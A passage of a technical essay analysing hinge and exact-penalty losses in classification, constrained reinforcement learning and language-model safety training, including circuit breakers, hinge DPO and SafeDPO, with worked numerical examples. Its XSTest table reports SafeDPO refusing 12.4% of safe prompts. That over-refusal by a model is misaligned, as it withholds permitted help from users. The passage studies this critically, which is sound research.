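Adversarial training similarly reduces accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on four tests. The most robust network in each test was 4.0 to 21.0 percentage points less accurate on unchanged images than the best ordinary network of its year. Differences in architecture explain some of that gap, but the average gap was still 3.5 to 17.5 points when the ordinary networks had the same or a similar architecture.

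More data helps both approaches, with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The current record for adversarial training, about 74%, took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A fitted trend predicts a ceiling near 90%, which would take about 10³⁰ operations to reach.

### When minimising the loss doesn't minimise robust error

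Training may not produce the most robust classifier, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In ordinary two-class problems, the hinge loss is calibrated, meaning that minimising its expected value also minimises errors. But Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that for linear classifiers, no convex margin-based loss, including the hinge and logistic losses, is calibrated for error under attack.

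Suppose an allowed change can move the score by up to γ, where γ is less than 1. An answer is then robust only if its margin exceeds γ. A score of 0 always counts as an error, because a change can push it to either side. Now take an input whose label is +1 with probability 0.51:

| Score | Expected hinge loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 49% |

Without attacks, this difference of 0.02 in expected loss could correspond to at most 2 percentage points of error, but here it corresponds to 51. At a probability of exactly one half, the two scores have the same expected loss, so minimizing it no longer favors the robust one. Other convex losses have the same problem because, when both labels are equally likely, the average loss at scores s and −s is never below the loss at 0.

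Taking the loss at the worst allowed change, as adversarial training tries to do, doesn't solve the problem. Awasthi and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, proved this for convex losses that never increase with the margin. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extends the negative results to neural networks and to the set of all functions. Giving up convexity isn't enough either, since Meunier and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, showed that the usual sigmoid and ramp losses also fail. A ramp loss is a hinge loss with a cap, so all very wrong answers have the same loss. If it falls linearly from 1 at a score of −1 to 0 at a score of 1, its values at s and −s add up to 1, so when both labels are equally likely, every score has the same expected loss.

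Shifting the ramp removes this tie. If the loss stays at 1 up to a score of 0 and then falls to 0 at a score of 1, the expected loss with equally likely labels is 1 at a score of 0 and ½ at a score of 1. But the loss is flat for every wrong answer, so misclassified examples provide no gradient for training.

Another repair is to keep the convex loss and restrict the data. Bao and colleagues show that a convex loss can be calibrated under a low-noise assumption, which requires label probabilities to stay away from one half. For example, if the more likely label always has a probability of at least 70%, the expected hinge loss at a score of 0 is at least 0.4 above the minimum.

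Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the lack of calibration may help explain why robust accuracy is so much lower than ordinary accuracy. That is possible, but the theorems depend on ambiguous cases, and most benchmark photographs have a clear label. The lack of calibration doesn't affect certificates, because they are proofs about a trained network and hold regardless of the loss used to train it.

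### Penalties inside a language model

Lipschitz certificates have had little success with transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers multiply the input by weights computed from that input, so there is no upper limit on how much they can magnify a change in the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of the image networks above. Researchers have begun to certify text classifiers against a number of edits instead of a distance.

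Some safety methods nevertheless put penalties on a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use a hinge on the cosine between the original model's activations and those of the model in training, both measured on harmful text:

loss = max(0, cosine(original activations, new activations))

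The cosine between the original and current activations is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training starts with a loss of 1 and turns the activations away from the original direction until the loss reaches zero, after which the hinge has no further effect. A second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original. This loss was more stable than the alternatives Zou and colleagues tried, one of which failed to converge. Because the cosine ignores length, the loss did not limit the size of the activations, which often grew dramatically.

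A zero loss shows only that the activations on the training texts have turned away from their original directions. It does not limit what the model writes in reply to a new prompt, so evidence for safety has to come from tests. Schwinn (2024) retested circuit breakers in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* and concluded that their reported robustness may have been overestimated.

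The safety-direction penalty is a similar method that uses a square instead of a hinge. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, studied two small Qwen2.5 models that gave more harmful answers after training on harmless mathematics, code and reasoning problems. At each layer they calculated a safety direction, the average difference between the activations for a refusal and for a harmful answer. They penalised the squared movement along this direction, averaged over a chosen set of layers. The penalty has no flat part, and it discourages movement towards refusal as much as away from it. Zhu and colleagues chose the square because the smaller model moved in opposite directions at different layers.

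They tested each model on 300 harmful requests, with another language model judging the answers. The table gives the share of requests that the models fulfilled:

| Model | Before reasoning training | No penalty | Narrower penalty | Wider penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 10.0% | 20.3% | 18.7% (layers 20–26) | 10.0% (layers 19–32) |
| 7 billion parameters | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% (layers 15–19) | 19.3% (layers 15–23) |

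Extending the penalty to more layers restored safety in the smaller model but undid most of the improvement in the larger one. In the smaller model, the narrower penalty had reduced average movement to almost zero in the layers it covered, but later layers still moved about as much as before. In the larger model, movement in the first layer outside the penalty's range grew from −2.66 to −5.90 under the wider penalty (negative values point away from refusal). Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse result to the added layers, which mostly handle general abilities. They say that restricting those layers pushed the changes deeper into the network.

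The results don't establish that explanation. When Zhu and colleagues varied the penalty weight in the smaller model, the harmful share was 10.3% at a weight of 0.05, 18.0% at 0.1 and 10.0% at 0.5. These changes are about as large as the 8-point effect of widening the penalty in the larger model. Zhu and colleagues list only one training run per setting, so chance variation between runs could account for part of that effect.

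## When a penalty is enough to enforce a limit

A penalty discourages violations of a limit but doesn't rule them out. Cortes and Vapnik's classifier, for example, could allow some violations in return for a wider margin. But if the penalty is high enough, no violation is worthwhile, and the best solution to the penalised problem also solves the problem with the limit. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact.

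Suppose we want to make x as large as possible between 0 and 3, with a limit of 1. The answer is obviously 1. The hinge version of the problem is

maximise x − λ · max(0, x − 1)

Above the limit, each extra unit of x adds 1 to the reward and λ to the penalty. With λ = 2, every violation lowers the net reward, so the best choice is x = 1. The best choice rises to x = 3 when λ = 0.5, because exceeding the limit then still increases the net reward.

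A squared penalty, (λ/2)(x − 1)² for x above 1, has a slope of λ(x − 1), which reaches 1 only at x = 1 + 1/λ. That is the best choice whenever λ is at least 0.5, so the solution always overshoots, even if only to 1.01 at λ = 100. The table adds the signed gap from Lagrangian training, with the objective x − λ(x − 1):

| Weight λ | Best x with hinge | Best x with squared penalty | Best x with signed gap |
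|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | anything from 1 to 3 | 2 | anything from 0 to 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

The signed gap gives credit for staying below the limit, so a weight of 2 drives x down to 0. The right answer, x = 1, is optimal only when the weight is exactly 1, and then every other x scores equally well. This weight is the optimal Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is loosened. Moving the limit from 1 to 1.1 raises the best x by 0.1, a rate of 1.

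The exact penalty theorem states that a hinge with any finite weight above the optimal multiplier has the same solutions as the constrained problem. In its simplest form it requires a concave reward, a convex cost and at least one choice strictly below the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, give a short proof:

1. At the optimal multiplier, no choice has a higher value of reward − multiplier × (cost − limit) than the constrained solution. This step needs the concave reward and convex cost.
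2. For a choice that breaks the limit, the hinge subtracts more than the multiplier does, because its weight is larger.
3. The penalised score of that choice is therefore below the constrained solution's reward. The constrained solution pays no penalty, so it wins.

### How large the weight must be

Burke's *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (1991) traces exact penalization to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967, and to an earlier linear programming technique that puts a very large penalty on violations. Zangwill's *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions* showed that in the concave case, one unconstrained problem, or at most a finite sequence of them, can replace the constrained problem.

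We can compute Zangwill's bound on the weight without knowing the multiplier. We pick any choice strictly below the limit, subtract its reward from the best permitted reward, add 1, and divide by the choice's distance below the limit. In our example, x = 0 gives (1 − 0 + 1)/1 = 2, so any weight above 2 is enough. If we knew only that the reward can't exceed 3, we would use 3 in place of the best permitted reward and get 4. Pandit and colleagues' theorem for language models also relies on the range of rewards.

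Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, worked out which penalties can be exact. The penalty must start rising at a positive rate as soon as a violation begins, so a squared penalty does not qualify. Adding a hinge to the squared penalty makes it exact, but also brings back the corner where the violation begins.

With several limits, the required weight depends on how the penalty combines the violations. Suppose two limits have multipliers of 0.3 and 4. If the penalty adds up the hinges, a common weight above 4 is enough. If it penalizes only the larger violation, the weight must exceed the sum of the multipliers, 4.3, because that single penalty may have to outweigh the gains from breaking both limits at once.

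### When no finite weight is large enough

A finite penalty cannot enforce every limit. Suppose we maximise x subject to x² ≤ 0, which allows only x = 0. With penalty weight λ, the objective becomes x − λx², which is largest at x = 1/(2λ), and this is positive for every finite λ. No finite weight is enough because the gain from loosening the limit, relative to the size of the change, grows without bound as the change shrinks. Loosening the limit from 0 to 0.0001 raises the best x to 0.01, a gain 100 times as large as the change, while loosening it to only 0.000001 gives a gain 1,000 times as large as the change.

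Burke calls a problem "calm" at a solution if the gain from slightly loosening its limits is at most a fixed multiple of the change. He proves that a solution has a finite exact weight if and only if the problem is calm there. Under fairly mild conditions, almost every small shift of the limits gives a calm problem. In the example, any limit above zero makes the problem calm.

Zero is a natural limit for harm, but a finite penalty may not enforce it. Consider a prompt with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. The safe response has a cost of 0, and the harmful one has a cost of 1 and a reward 1 higher. With β = 0.1 for the KL term in RLHF, the best policy under a per-response hinge with weight λ gives the harmful response odds of exp((1 − λ)/0.1). A weight of 2 reduces the odds to about 1 in 22,000, but no finite weight makes them zero. This is why the equivalence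 that Peng and colleagues proved needs λ to grow without bound. If we instead allow the harmful response a probability of 1% and put the hinge on the average cost, any weight above about 1.46 enforces that limit exactly.

### Adjusting the weight during training

Lagrangian training adjusts the penalty weight, called the multiplier, so no one has to choose it in advance. It raises the multiplier when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. This can be difficult because the policy and the multiplier each keep changing in response to the other.

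Suppose that training in the first example picks the best x for the current multiplier, then changes the multiplier by 0.1 × (x − 1). If the multiplier starts at 0.95, training picks x = 3 and raises the multiplier to 1.15. It then picks x = 0 twice, which lowers the multiplier to 1.05 and then to 0.95, and the cycle repeats. The average x over the cycle is 1, which is the limit, but training never picks x = 1.

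Many convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods cover only an average of this kind. One could use the average by saving all the policies and picking one at random for each run, but in this example a third of the runs would exceed the limit by 2. Real training changes the policy gradually, which smooths the jumps, but the policy can still circle the solution.

These oscillations also appear in experiments. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* that results could become dramatically worse when the multiplier changed faster, and they recommend changing it much more slowly than the policy. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), on autonomous driving, reports instability in a method that trains a second network to predict a separate multiplier for each situation, and offers a hinge with one fixed weight as an alternative. Oscillation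 also led Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) to choose a hinge in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, which presents a method for inferring unknown limits from experts' behaviour.

### Penalties for simulated robots

In reinforcement learning for control, a simulated robot repeatedly observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward and a cost. The limit usually applies to the average total cost per episode. A common training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), collects experience with the current policy and then restricts how much one update can change the policy's action probabilities.

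Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a hinge to this method and called the result P3O. Each update subtracts

λ · max(0, current average cost + predicted change in cost − limit)

The prediction relies on the situations the old policy encountered, and a new policy may encounter different ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case error from this shortcut grows in proportion to the penalty weight and to the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies. A weight large enough to make the penalty exact can therefore amplify errors in the cost estimate.

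They used a weight of 20 and trained each method five times. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns rewards for running around a wide circle but must stay in a narrower region. In PointGather, a moving point collects apples and avoids bombs. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an older method, solves an approximate constrained problem at every update.

| Method | AntCircle return | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather return | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
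|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |

P3O had the highest return in both tasks and used most of its cost allowance on AntCircle, where the Lagrangian method left almost half unused. Its average cost on PointGather was slightly over the limit, but by much less than the uncertainty of ±0.10.

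The six-task evaluation, by largely the same team, set a stricter goal of no violations at any step. Its method, Unrolling Safety Layer, has two stages. A hinge with a fixed weight of 5 first trains the policy to keep the predicted future cost of each action below 0.1. Before the robot acts, a correction step then adjusts the proposed action up to 20 times to reduce any remaining excess. The table gives the return and the percentage of test steps with a violation for five of the tasks:

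| Task | Hinge and correction | One multiplier | Multiplier for each situation | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running below a speed limit | 966; 0.63% | 897; 27.17% | 979; 1.07% | 1,382; 95.34% |
| Balancing a pole | 228; 0.00% | 232; 0.03% | 214; 0.02% | 238; 12.89% |
| Flying along a path | 242; 0.17% | 241; 5.77% | 218; 6.33% | 249; 48.40% |
| Pushing a cube | 0.96; 0.17% | 0.77; 6.28% | 0.92; 3.48% | 0.16; 12.56% |
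| Driving | 0.73; 0.85% | 0.74; 1.85% | 0.69; 0.66% | 0.80; 3.81% |

These results are for the hinge and the correction together. On the speed-limit task, the hinge alone had a violation rate of 5.05%, compared with 1.07% for the best Lagrangian method, which uses a multiplier for each situation. The correction alone had a rate of 38.87% because it started from actions too far from safe ones. The hinge therefore accounted for much of the reduction in violations on this task.

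The hinge alone had a rate of 0.49% on the flying task. That figure comes from a separate comparison in which the rate without a limit is 24.20%, exactly half the 48.40% in the main results. If every rate in that comparison is halved, the hinge's rate would be about 1%, still well below both Lagrangian methods.

The more recent comparison by Milosevic and colleagues covers eight tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per method. P3O ended over the limit on two tasks, and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on four. On the four locomotion tasks, P3O's returns were competitive. In the one with a hopping robot, it earned 1,633 at a cost of 14.6, while the Lagrangian method earned 240 at a cost of 38.8. The navigation tasks were harder for both:

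| Task | P3O return; cost | Lagrangian return; cost | C3PO return; cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 0.2; 40.9 | 0.3; 39.2 | 2.3; 53.4 |
| PointGoal | 5.7; 17.1 | 9.4; 22.5 | 23.8; 37.9 |
| RacecarCircle | 0.9; 13.1 | 30.9; 31.7 | 25.9; 5.0 |
| PointPush | 0.7; 14.1 | 0.6; 18.2 | 4.5; 20.2 |

Milosevic and colleagues' method, C3PO, starts the hinge penalty before the cost reaches the limit. Each update can use only 5% of the remaining allowance without a penalty. If the limit is 25 and the current cost is 15, the penalty begins at 15.5. With this slower approach to the limit, C3PO earned much higher returns than P3O on navigation. But it far exceeded the limit on two of the four navigation tasks, so its higher returns there do not show that it is better than methods that stayed within the limit.

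### Why the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks

A neural network's reward is not concave in its weights, nor is its cost convex, so a hinge penalty may not enforce the limit even when λ exceeds the multiplier. Suppose the reward in the first example were x² instead of x. The constrained solution is still x = 1, and the multiplier is now 2, the slope of x² at that point. With λ = 3, the penalty exceeds the multiplier, but x = 3 scores 9 − 6 = 3, while x = 1 scores only 1.

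For problems like this, Han and Mangasarian prove only that, under suitable conditions, the constrained solution is better than nearby choices. Training that starts at 1.2 moves down to 1, but training that starts at 2 moves up to 3. A weight above 4 makes x = 1 the best choice overall, but with a weight of 4.5, training that starts at 2.5 still moves up to 3.

The proof for P3O does not address this difficulty. It assumes that the constrained solution also optimises the Lagrangian, which is true in convex problems but not in the example with x². It also allows the penalty weight to equal the multiplier, although the first table shows that choices above the limit can then tie with the right answer.

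Local optima can also keep the reward low even when the policy stays within the limit. On RacecarCircle, P3O earned a reward of 0.9 with a cost of 13.1, far below the limit of 25. C3PO earned 25.9 at an even lower cost, so P3O missed a much better policy within the limit. Milosevic and colleagues argue that methods which reach the limit too early are more likely to get stuck like this.

Noise in the cost estimate spreads the hinge's change in slope over a range around the limit. In the original example, suppose each measurement of x is too high or too low by 0.2, with equal probability. Between 0.8 and 1.2, only half the measurements trigger the penalty, so its average slope is λ/2. A weight of 1.5 now gives x = 1.2, even though it is above the multiplier. A weight of 3 gives x = 0.8, which is safe but gives up some reward. If every measurement is too low by 0.2, x settles at 1.2 however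 large the weight is.

The multiplier is unknown in advance and depends on the units of reward, so multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies it by 10. In P3O, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the estimates to a standard range so that one weight would suit different tasks. In the six-task evaluation, results on the speed-limit task hardly changed once the weight was large enough. In some very dangerous situations, however, the required weight may have no upper bound.

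A large weight also makes training less steady, because the hinge has no slope until x crosses the limit. Suppose each training step moves x by 0.1 times the slope of the objective. From 0.95, x goes to 1.05. With λ = 2, it then returns to 0.95 and hovers around the limit. With λ = 20, it falls to 0 and needs about ten steps to climb back. Smaller steps reduce the swings but slow training. Gaurav and colleagues describe a related problem in learning constraints, where the hinge term vanishes once the solution meets the limit, and the rest of the objective can then push the solution back over it.

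Finally, the limit may be impossible to meet. If x had to lie between 2 and 3, a hinge with λ = 2 would settle at 2 and leave a violation of 1. Training would finish normally, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would keep growing, which would give some warning. A remaining violation doesn't prove the limit is impossible to meet, though. On CarButton, all three methods in the table ended far above 25, but another Lagrangian method averaged 23.8, with a return of −1.2.

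## Experiments with margins between safe and unsafe responses

A penalty on a response's cost needs a trained cost model and a limit. A hinge on a pair, max(0, γ − M), needs only two responses to the same prompt and a label for the safer one. The main versions all stop widening the gap M at a target γ but measure M differently (|y| is the number of tokens in a response):

| Method | Gap M |
|---|---|
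| SLiC-HF | log π(y⁺\|x) − log π(y⁻\|x) |
| Hinge DPO | βρ |
| ReLU-based Preference Optimization | log π(y⁺\|x)/\|y⁺\| − log π(y⁻\|x)/\|y⁻\| |

SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) dates from 2023 and has a second loss term that keeps good responses likely. Wu and colleagues proposed ReLU-based Preference Optimization.

Dividing by length matters for safety because refusals are usually short. Suppose a 20-token refusal has a log-probability of −30 and a 60-token harmful answer has −72. The SLiC-HF gap is 42 in favour of the refusal, far above a target of 1, so the pair has no loss. Per token, the refusal scores −1.5 and the harmful answer −1.2, so the gap is −0.3 and training on the pair continues.

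### When a pair drops out of training

While the gap is below the target, a training step with hinge DPO moves the model's weights in the direction

β · (∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x))

Here ∇ stands for the change in weights that raises a quantity fastest, so the step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Once the gap exceeds the target, the loss is flat and the pair stops affecting training. The pair can affect training again if steps for other pairs, which change the same weights, shrink its gap below the target.

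DPO moves the weights in the same direction but multiplies the step by σ(−βρ). This factor starts at 0.5 and falls towards zero as the gap grows, but never reaches it.

With a target of 1 and β = 0.1, a pair stops contributing to the loss only when ρ reaches 10, meaning the ratio of the two probabilities has grown about 22,000-fold. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, found that a 0.5-billion-parameter model rarely reached the margin. At β = 0.1, most examples stayed on the sloping part of the hinge throughout training. At β = 1 or more, so many stopped contributing after a few iterations that training could stall.

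Yao and colleagues tested general answer quality, not safety. For each of 805 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo chose between each model's answer and one from an older OpenAI model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. APO-zero, the other method compared, has separate terms for raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one.

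| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.92% | 16.39% |
| DPO | 34.41% | 15.02% |
| Hinge DPO | 34.60% | 16.37% |
| APO-zero | 34.02% | 15.68% |
| APO-zero with a hinge | 36.02% | 17.07% |

The standard deviation of each win rate is about 1.7 points, so hinge DPO's lead of 0.2 points is well within the noise, and the 2-point gain for APO-zero is weak evidence. Yao and colleagues suggest that the hinge reduces length bias because easy pairs, where the longer answer wins, stop affecting training early. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that few examples reached the flat part of the hinge, where that would happen. They left measuring the share that did to future work.

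The hinge looks worse on a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists length-controlled win rates of 15.1% for SLiC-HF and 25.1% for DPO on a later version of the same benchmark. SLiC-HF also lacks DPO's reference policy and has an extra term, so the hinge may not be responsible for the 10-point difference.

### An early safety comparison

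*Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori and colleagues, 2025) compared the losses on safety. The researchers trained the 2024 model Falcon 11B on 47,077 pairs of responses, one safer than the other. Their "Safe-SLiC" is hinge DPO with a target of 1, since it measures the gap relative to the reference policy. They used a second model, Llama Guard 3, to judge the answers to about 14,000 risky prompts and 31,000 prompts that used attack techniques.

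| Training | Safe answers | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.42% | 45.60% |
| DPO | 99.30% | 1.04% |
| Hinge DPO (Safe-SLiC) | 99.84% | 0.44% |
| Squared loss (Safe-IPO) | 99.87% | 0.07% |

The hinge did slightly better than the logistic loss, but seven of the eleven trained models scored above 99%, so it is hard to rank them. The choice of pairs evidently mattered more than the shape of the loss. The benchmarks also did not test whether models refused harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100% on safety. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 1.2% to 0.2% with the hinge and to 0.4% with DPO, though the model had very little mathematical ability to begin with.

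### Target margins in logistic losses

Some methods put a target margin inside DPO's logistic loss. SimPO, from 2024, uses the same per-token gap as ReLU-based Preference Optimization, multiplies it by β and subtracts a fixed target before applying the logistic loss. DPO with an offset, also from 2024, does this with the ordinary DPO gap:

−log σ(βρ − offset)

The offset can be larger for pairs that differ more in quality, as in margin rescaling for parse trees.

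These losses are not hinges, because they have no flat part. The table shows the factor that multiplies the training step at different gaps, with a target of 2 for the hinge and an offset of 2:

| βρ | Hinge | DPO | DPO with an offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The offset moves DPO's curve two units to the right, so training updates are stronger at any given gap and stay strong until the gap is larger. At a gap of 2, where the hinge has its corner, the factor is still 0.5.

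### What a gap of 3 nats controls

Suppose that for one prompt the reference policy gives an unsafe response a probability of 0.2 and a safe one a probability of 0.1, so the unsafe response is twice as likely. Training then achieves ρ = 3, measured in nats. Each nat divides the ratio of the unsafe response's probability to the safe one's by e, about 2.72. Three nats therefore divide the ratio by about 20, from 2 to about 0.1.

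Many policies have this ratio:

| Policy | Safe response | Unsafe response | All other responses | Unsafe response per 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 200 |
| Safe response unchanged | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 10 |
| Safe response more likely | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 80 |
| Both less likely | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 1 |

The last three policies have the same loss under DPO or hinge DPO, and with a target of 3 nats the hinge is at its corner for all of them. If the safe response stays at 0.1, the unsafe one still appears about 10 times in 1,000. An unsafe-to-safe ratio of 0.1 limits the unsafe response to about 91 in 1,000, since the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But that limit applies only to this exact text. A paraphrase of it is one of "all other responses", which the loss doesn't constrain. If half of those other responses were harmful in the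 last row, the model would give a harmful answer about 495 times in 1,000.

In that row, the gap has moved in the right direction, but the preferred response has become ten times less likely. Researchers call this drop in probability "likelihood displacement". It can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities.

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trace two weaknesses of DPO to its gradient. As the gap between the safe and unsafe responses grows, the gradient does less to raise the probability of the safe response, even if that response is still unlikely. A training step that widens the gap can also make responses outside the pair more likely, because all responses depend on the same weights. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a separate loss term for each response. One always raises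 the probability of a refusal, including after the first few words of a harmful answer, and the other lowers the probability of the harmful answer.

Yang and colleagues examine what happens when the reference policy prefers the wrong response, as it does here. Under RLHF, the optimal policy's log-ratio equals the reference policy's log-ratio, log(0.1/0.2) = −0.69, plus the reward difference divided by β. If the safe response's reward is only 0.05 higher and β = 0.1, the result is −0.69 + 0.5 = −0.19, so the optimal policy still gives the unsafe response about 1.2 times the probability of the safe one.

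For this reason, Yang and colleagues argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the reward difference is large enough to overcome the reference policy's preference on every pair. Otherwise, a policy can lower the DPO loss by improving on the reference while still giving the rejected response a higher probability. They also show that for very large β, the DPO loss approaches a hinge whose target is the reference policy's log-ratio. In the example this target is −0.69, so the loss would fall to zero once the unsafe response was less than twice as likely as the safe one.

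The warning about bad reference policies is sound, but the claim that the two methods then have different objectives is too strong. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough of them, the DPO loss and the RLHF objective have the same optimum, −0.19, so both methods favour the unsafe response. The methods differ when each pair has a single label, because DPO can then keep lowering its loss by widening the gap indefinitely.

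### How SafeDPO reorders the pairs

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limit on every response rather than from a margin between safe and unsafe ones. It uses data in which people have picked the more helpful of two responses and labelled each one safe or unsafe. In the ideal solution, unsafe responses have a reward of minus infinity and therefore a probability of zero. Safe responses keep the same relative probabilities as in ordinary RLHF.

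No one can train on a reward of minus infinity, but its effect on a preference pair is simple: any safe response beats any unsafe one. Kim and colleagues therefore edit the data before training:

- If the more helpful response is safe, they keep the pair as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two.
- If both are unsafe, they discard the pair.

Ordinary DPO on the edited pairs needs no reward model, cost model or new responses from the policy during training. Kim and colleagues prove that its loss equals the loss that the ideal rewards would produce.

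The theory assumes that on every prompt, the reference policy gives safe responses a total probability of at least some positive number δ. Without any safe response to choose, the limit would be impossible to meet. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a refusal is always available. Their proof replaces minus infinity with a finite penalty C on unsafe responses and gives a value that keeps the total unsafe probability at or below ε:

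C = (highest reward − lowest reward) + β · log((1 − δ)/δ) + β · log((1 − ε)/ε)

If rewards span 5 units and β = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, C is about 6.2. Reducing δ to one in a million raises C only to about 7.1, so safe responses can be very rare under the reference policy without requiring a much larger C. As C grows, the optimum approaches the ideal policy, though training may not find that optimum.

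### The safety margin Δ

Kim and colleagues then add a margin Δ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response:

−log σ(βρ − Δ)

Pairs of two safe responses keep the ordinary DPO loss. This is an offset in a logistic loss, so SafeDPO contains no hinge.

The proof that Δ leaves the optimum unchanged covers three kinds of pair. Pairs of two safe responses have no margin, and pairs of two unsafe responses have been removed from the data. In a mixed pair, the unsafe response already has zero probability at the optimum, so the gap is infinite and stays infinite after subtracting a margin of 10.

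A real language model never reaches that point, because it gives every text some probability. At any finite gap, Δ affects training. Kim and colleagues use Δ = 10 and β = 0.1 in their main experiments, so the factor on the training step for a mixed pair starts at 0.99995 instead of 0.5 and doesn't fall to 0.5 until ρ reaches 100 nats. In practice, the loss acts like the sloping part of a hinge whose corner training doesn't reach. Kim and colleagues point out that such a constant push against unsafe responses can make a model's text degenerate if Δ is too large.

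### What SafeDPO achieved

The main experiments used about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the kind of data Dai and colleagues collected for Safe RLHF. A cost model classified 97.2% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers as harmless, and GPT-4 classified all of them as harmless. For models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the share that the cost model classified as harmless ranged from 95.5% to 97.9%.

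Kim and colleagues varied the margin Δ from 0 to 20. The share of harmless answers was high even without a margin and stayed high across this range. Helpfulness fell at Δ = 50. They measured it with a reward model's score, scaled so that the starting model gets 0 and a model trained with DPO on helpfulness gets 10. They conclude that the reordering accounts for most of the safety gain, and support this by adding the same margin to three versions of ordinary DPO.

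| Preferences used for DPO | Harmless, Δ = 0 | Harmless, Δ = 10 | Helpfulness, Δ = 0 | Helpfulness, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 38.6% | 51.6% | 10.00 | 9.18 |
| Helpfulness, only pairs with a safe winner | 50.5% | 62.1% | 9.04 | 8.82 |
| Harmlessness | 76.8% | 93.9% | 1.04 | 3.43 |

SafeDPO's helpfulness score was 4.86, so it beat the last row on both measures. The second row shows that removing pairs with an unsafe winner isn't enough. In the last row, the share of harmful answers fell from 23% to 6%, so I think Kim and colleagues understate the gains from the margin when they call them modest. Δ apparently adds little once the pairs are in SafeDPO's order, but it adds a good deal when they are not.

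Five people also rated answers to 100 of the test questions:

| Model | Rated safe | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.0% | 86.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

The raters were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, so a thorough answer to a harmful question counted as helpful. Part of the drop in helpfulness is therefore an intended effect of safety training. SafeDPO matched Safe RLHF with a much simpler procedure.

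XSTest measures how often a model refuses safe requests. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game, and 200 unsafe ones. GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

| Method | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
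| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, and Safe RLHF refused 8. If a model gives no harmful answers in 200 independent trials, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict limit, which rules out every unsafe response, whereas a limit on the average cost allows a few. But the ideal policy in their theory wouldn't refuse the video-game question, because a helpful answer to it is safe. The refusals must come from how training on some prompts affects responses to others, which the theorem doesn't cover.

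### Is the margin only a heuristic?

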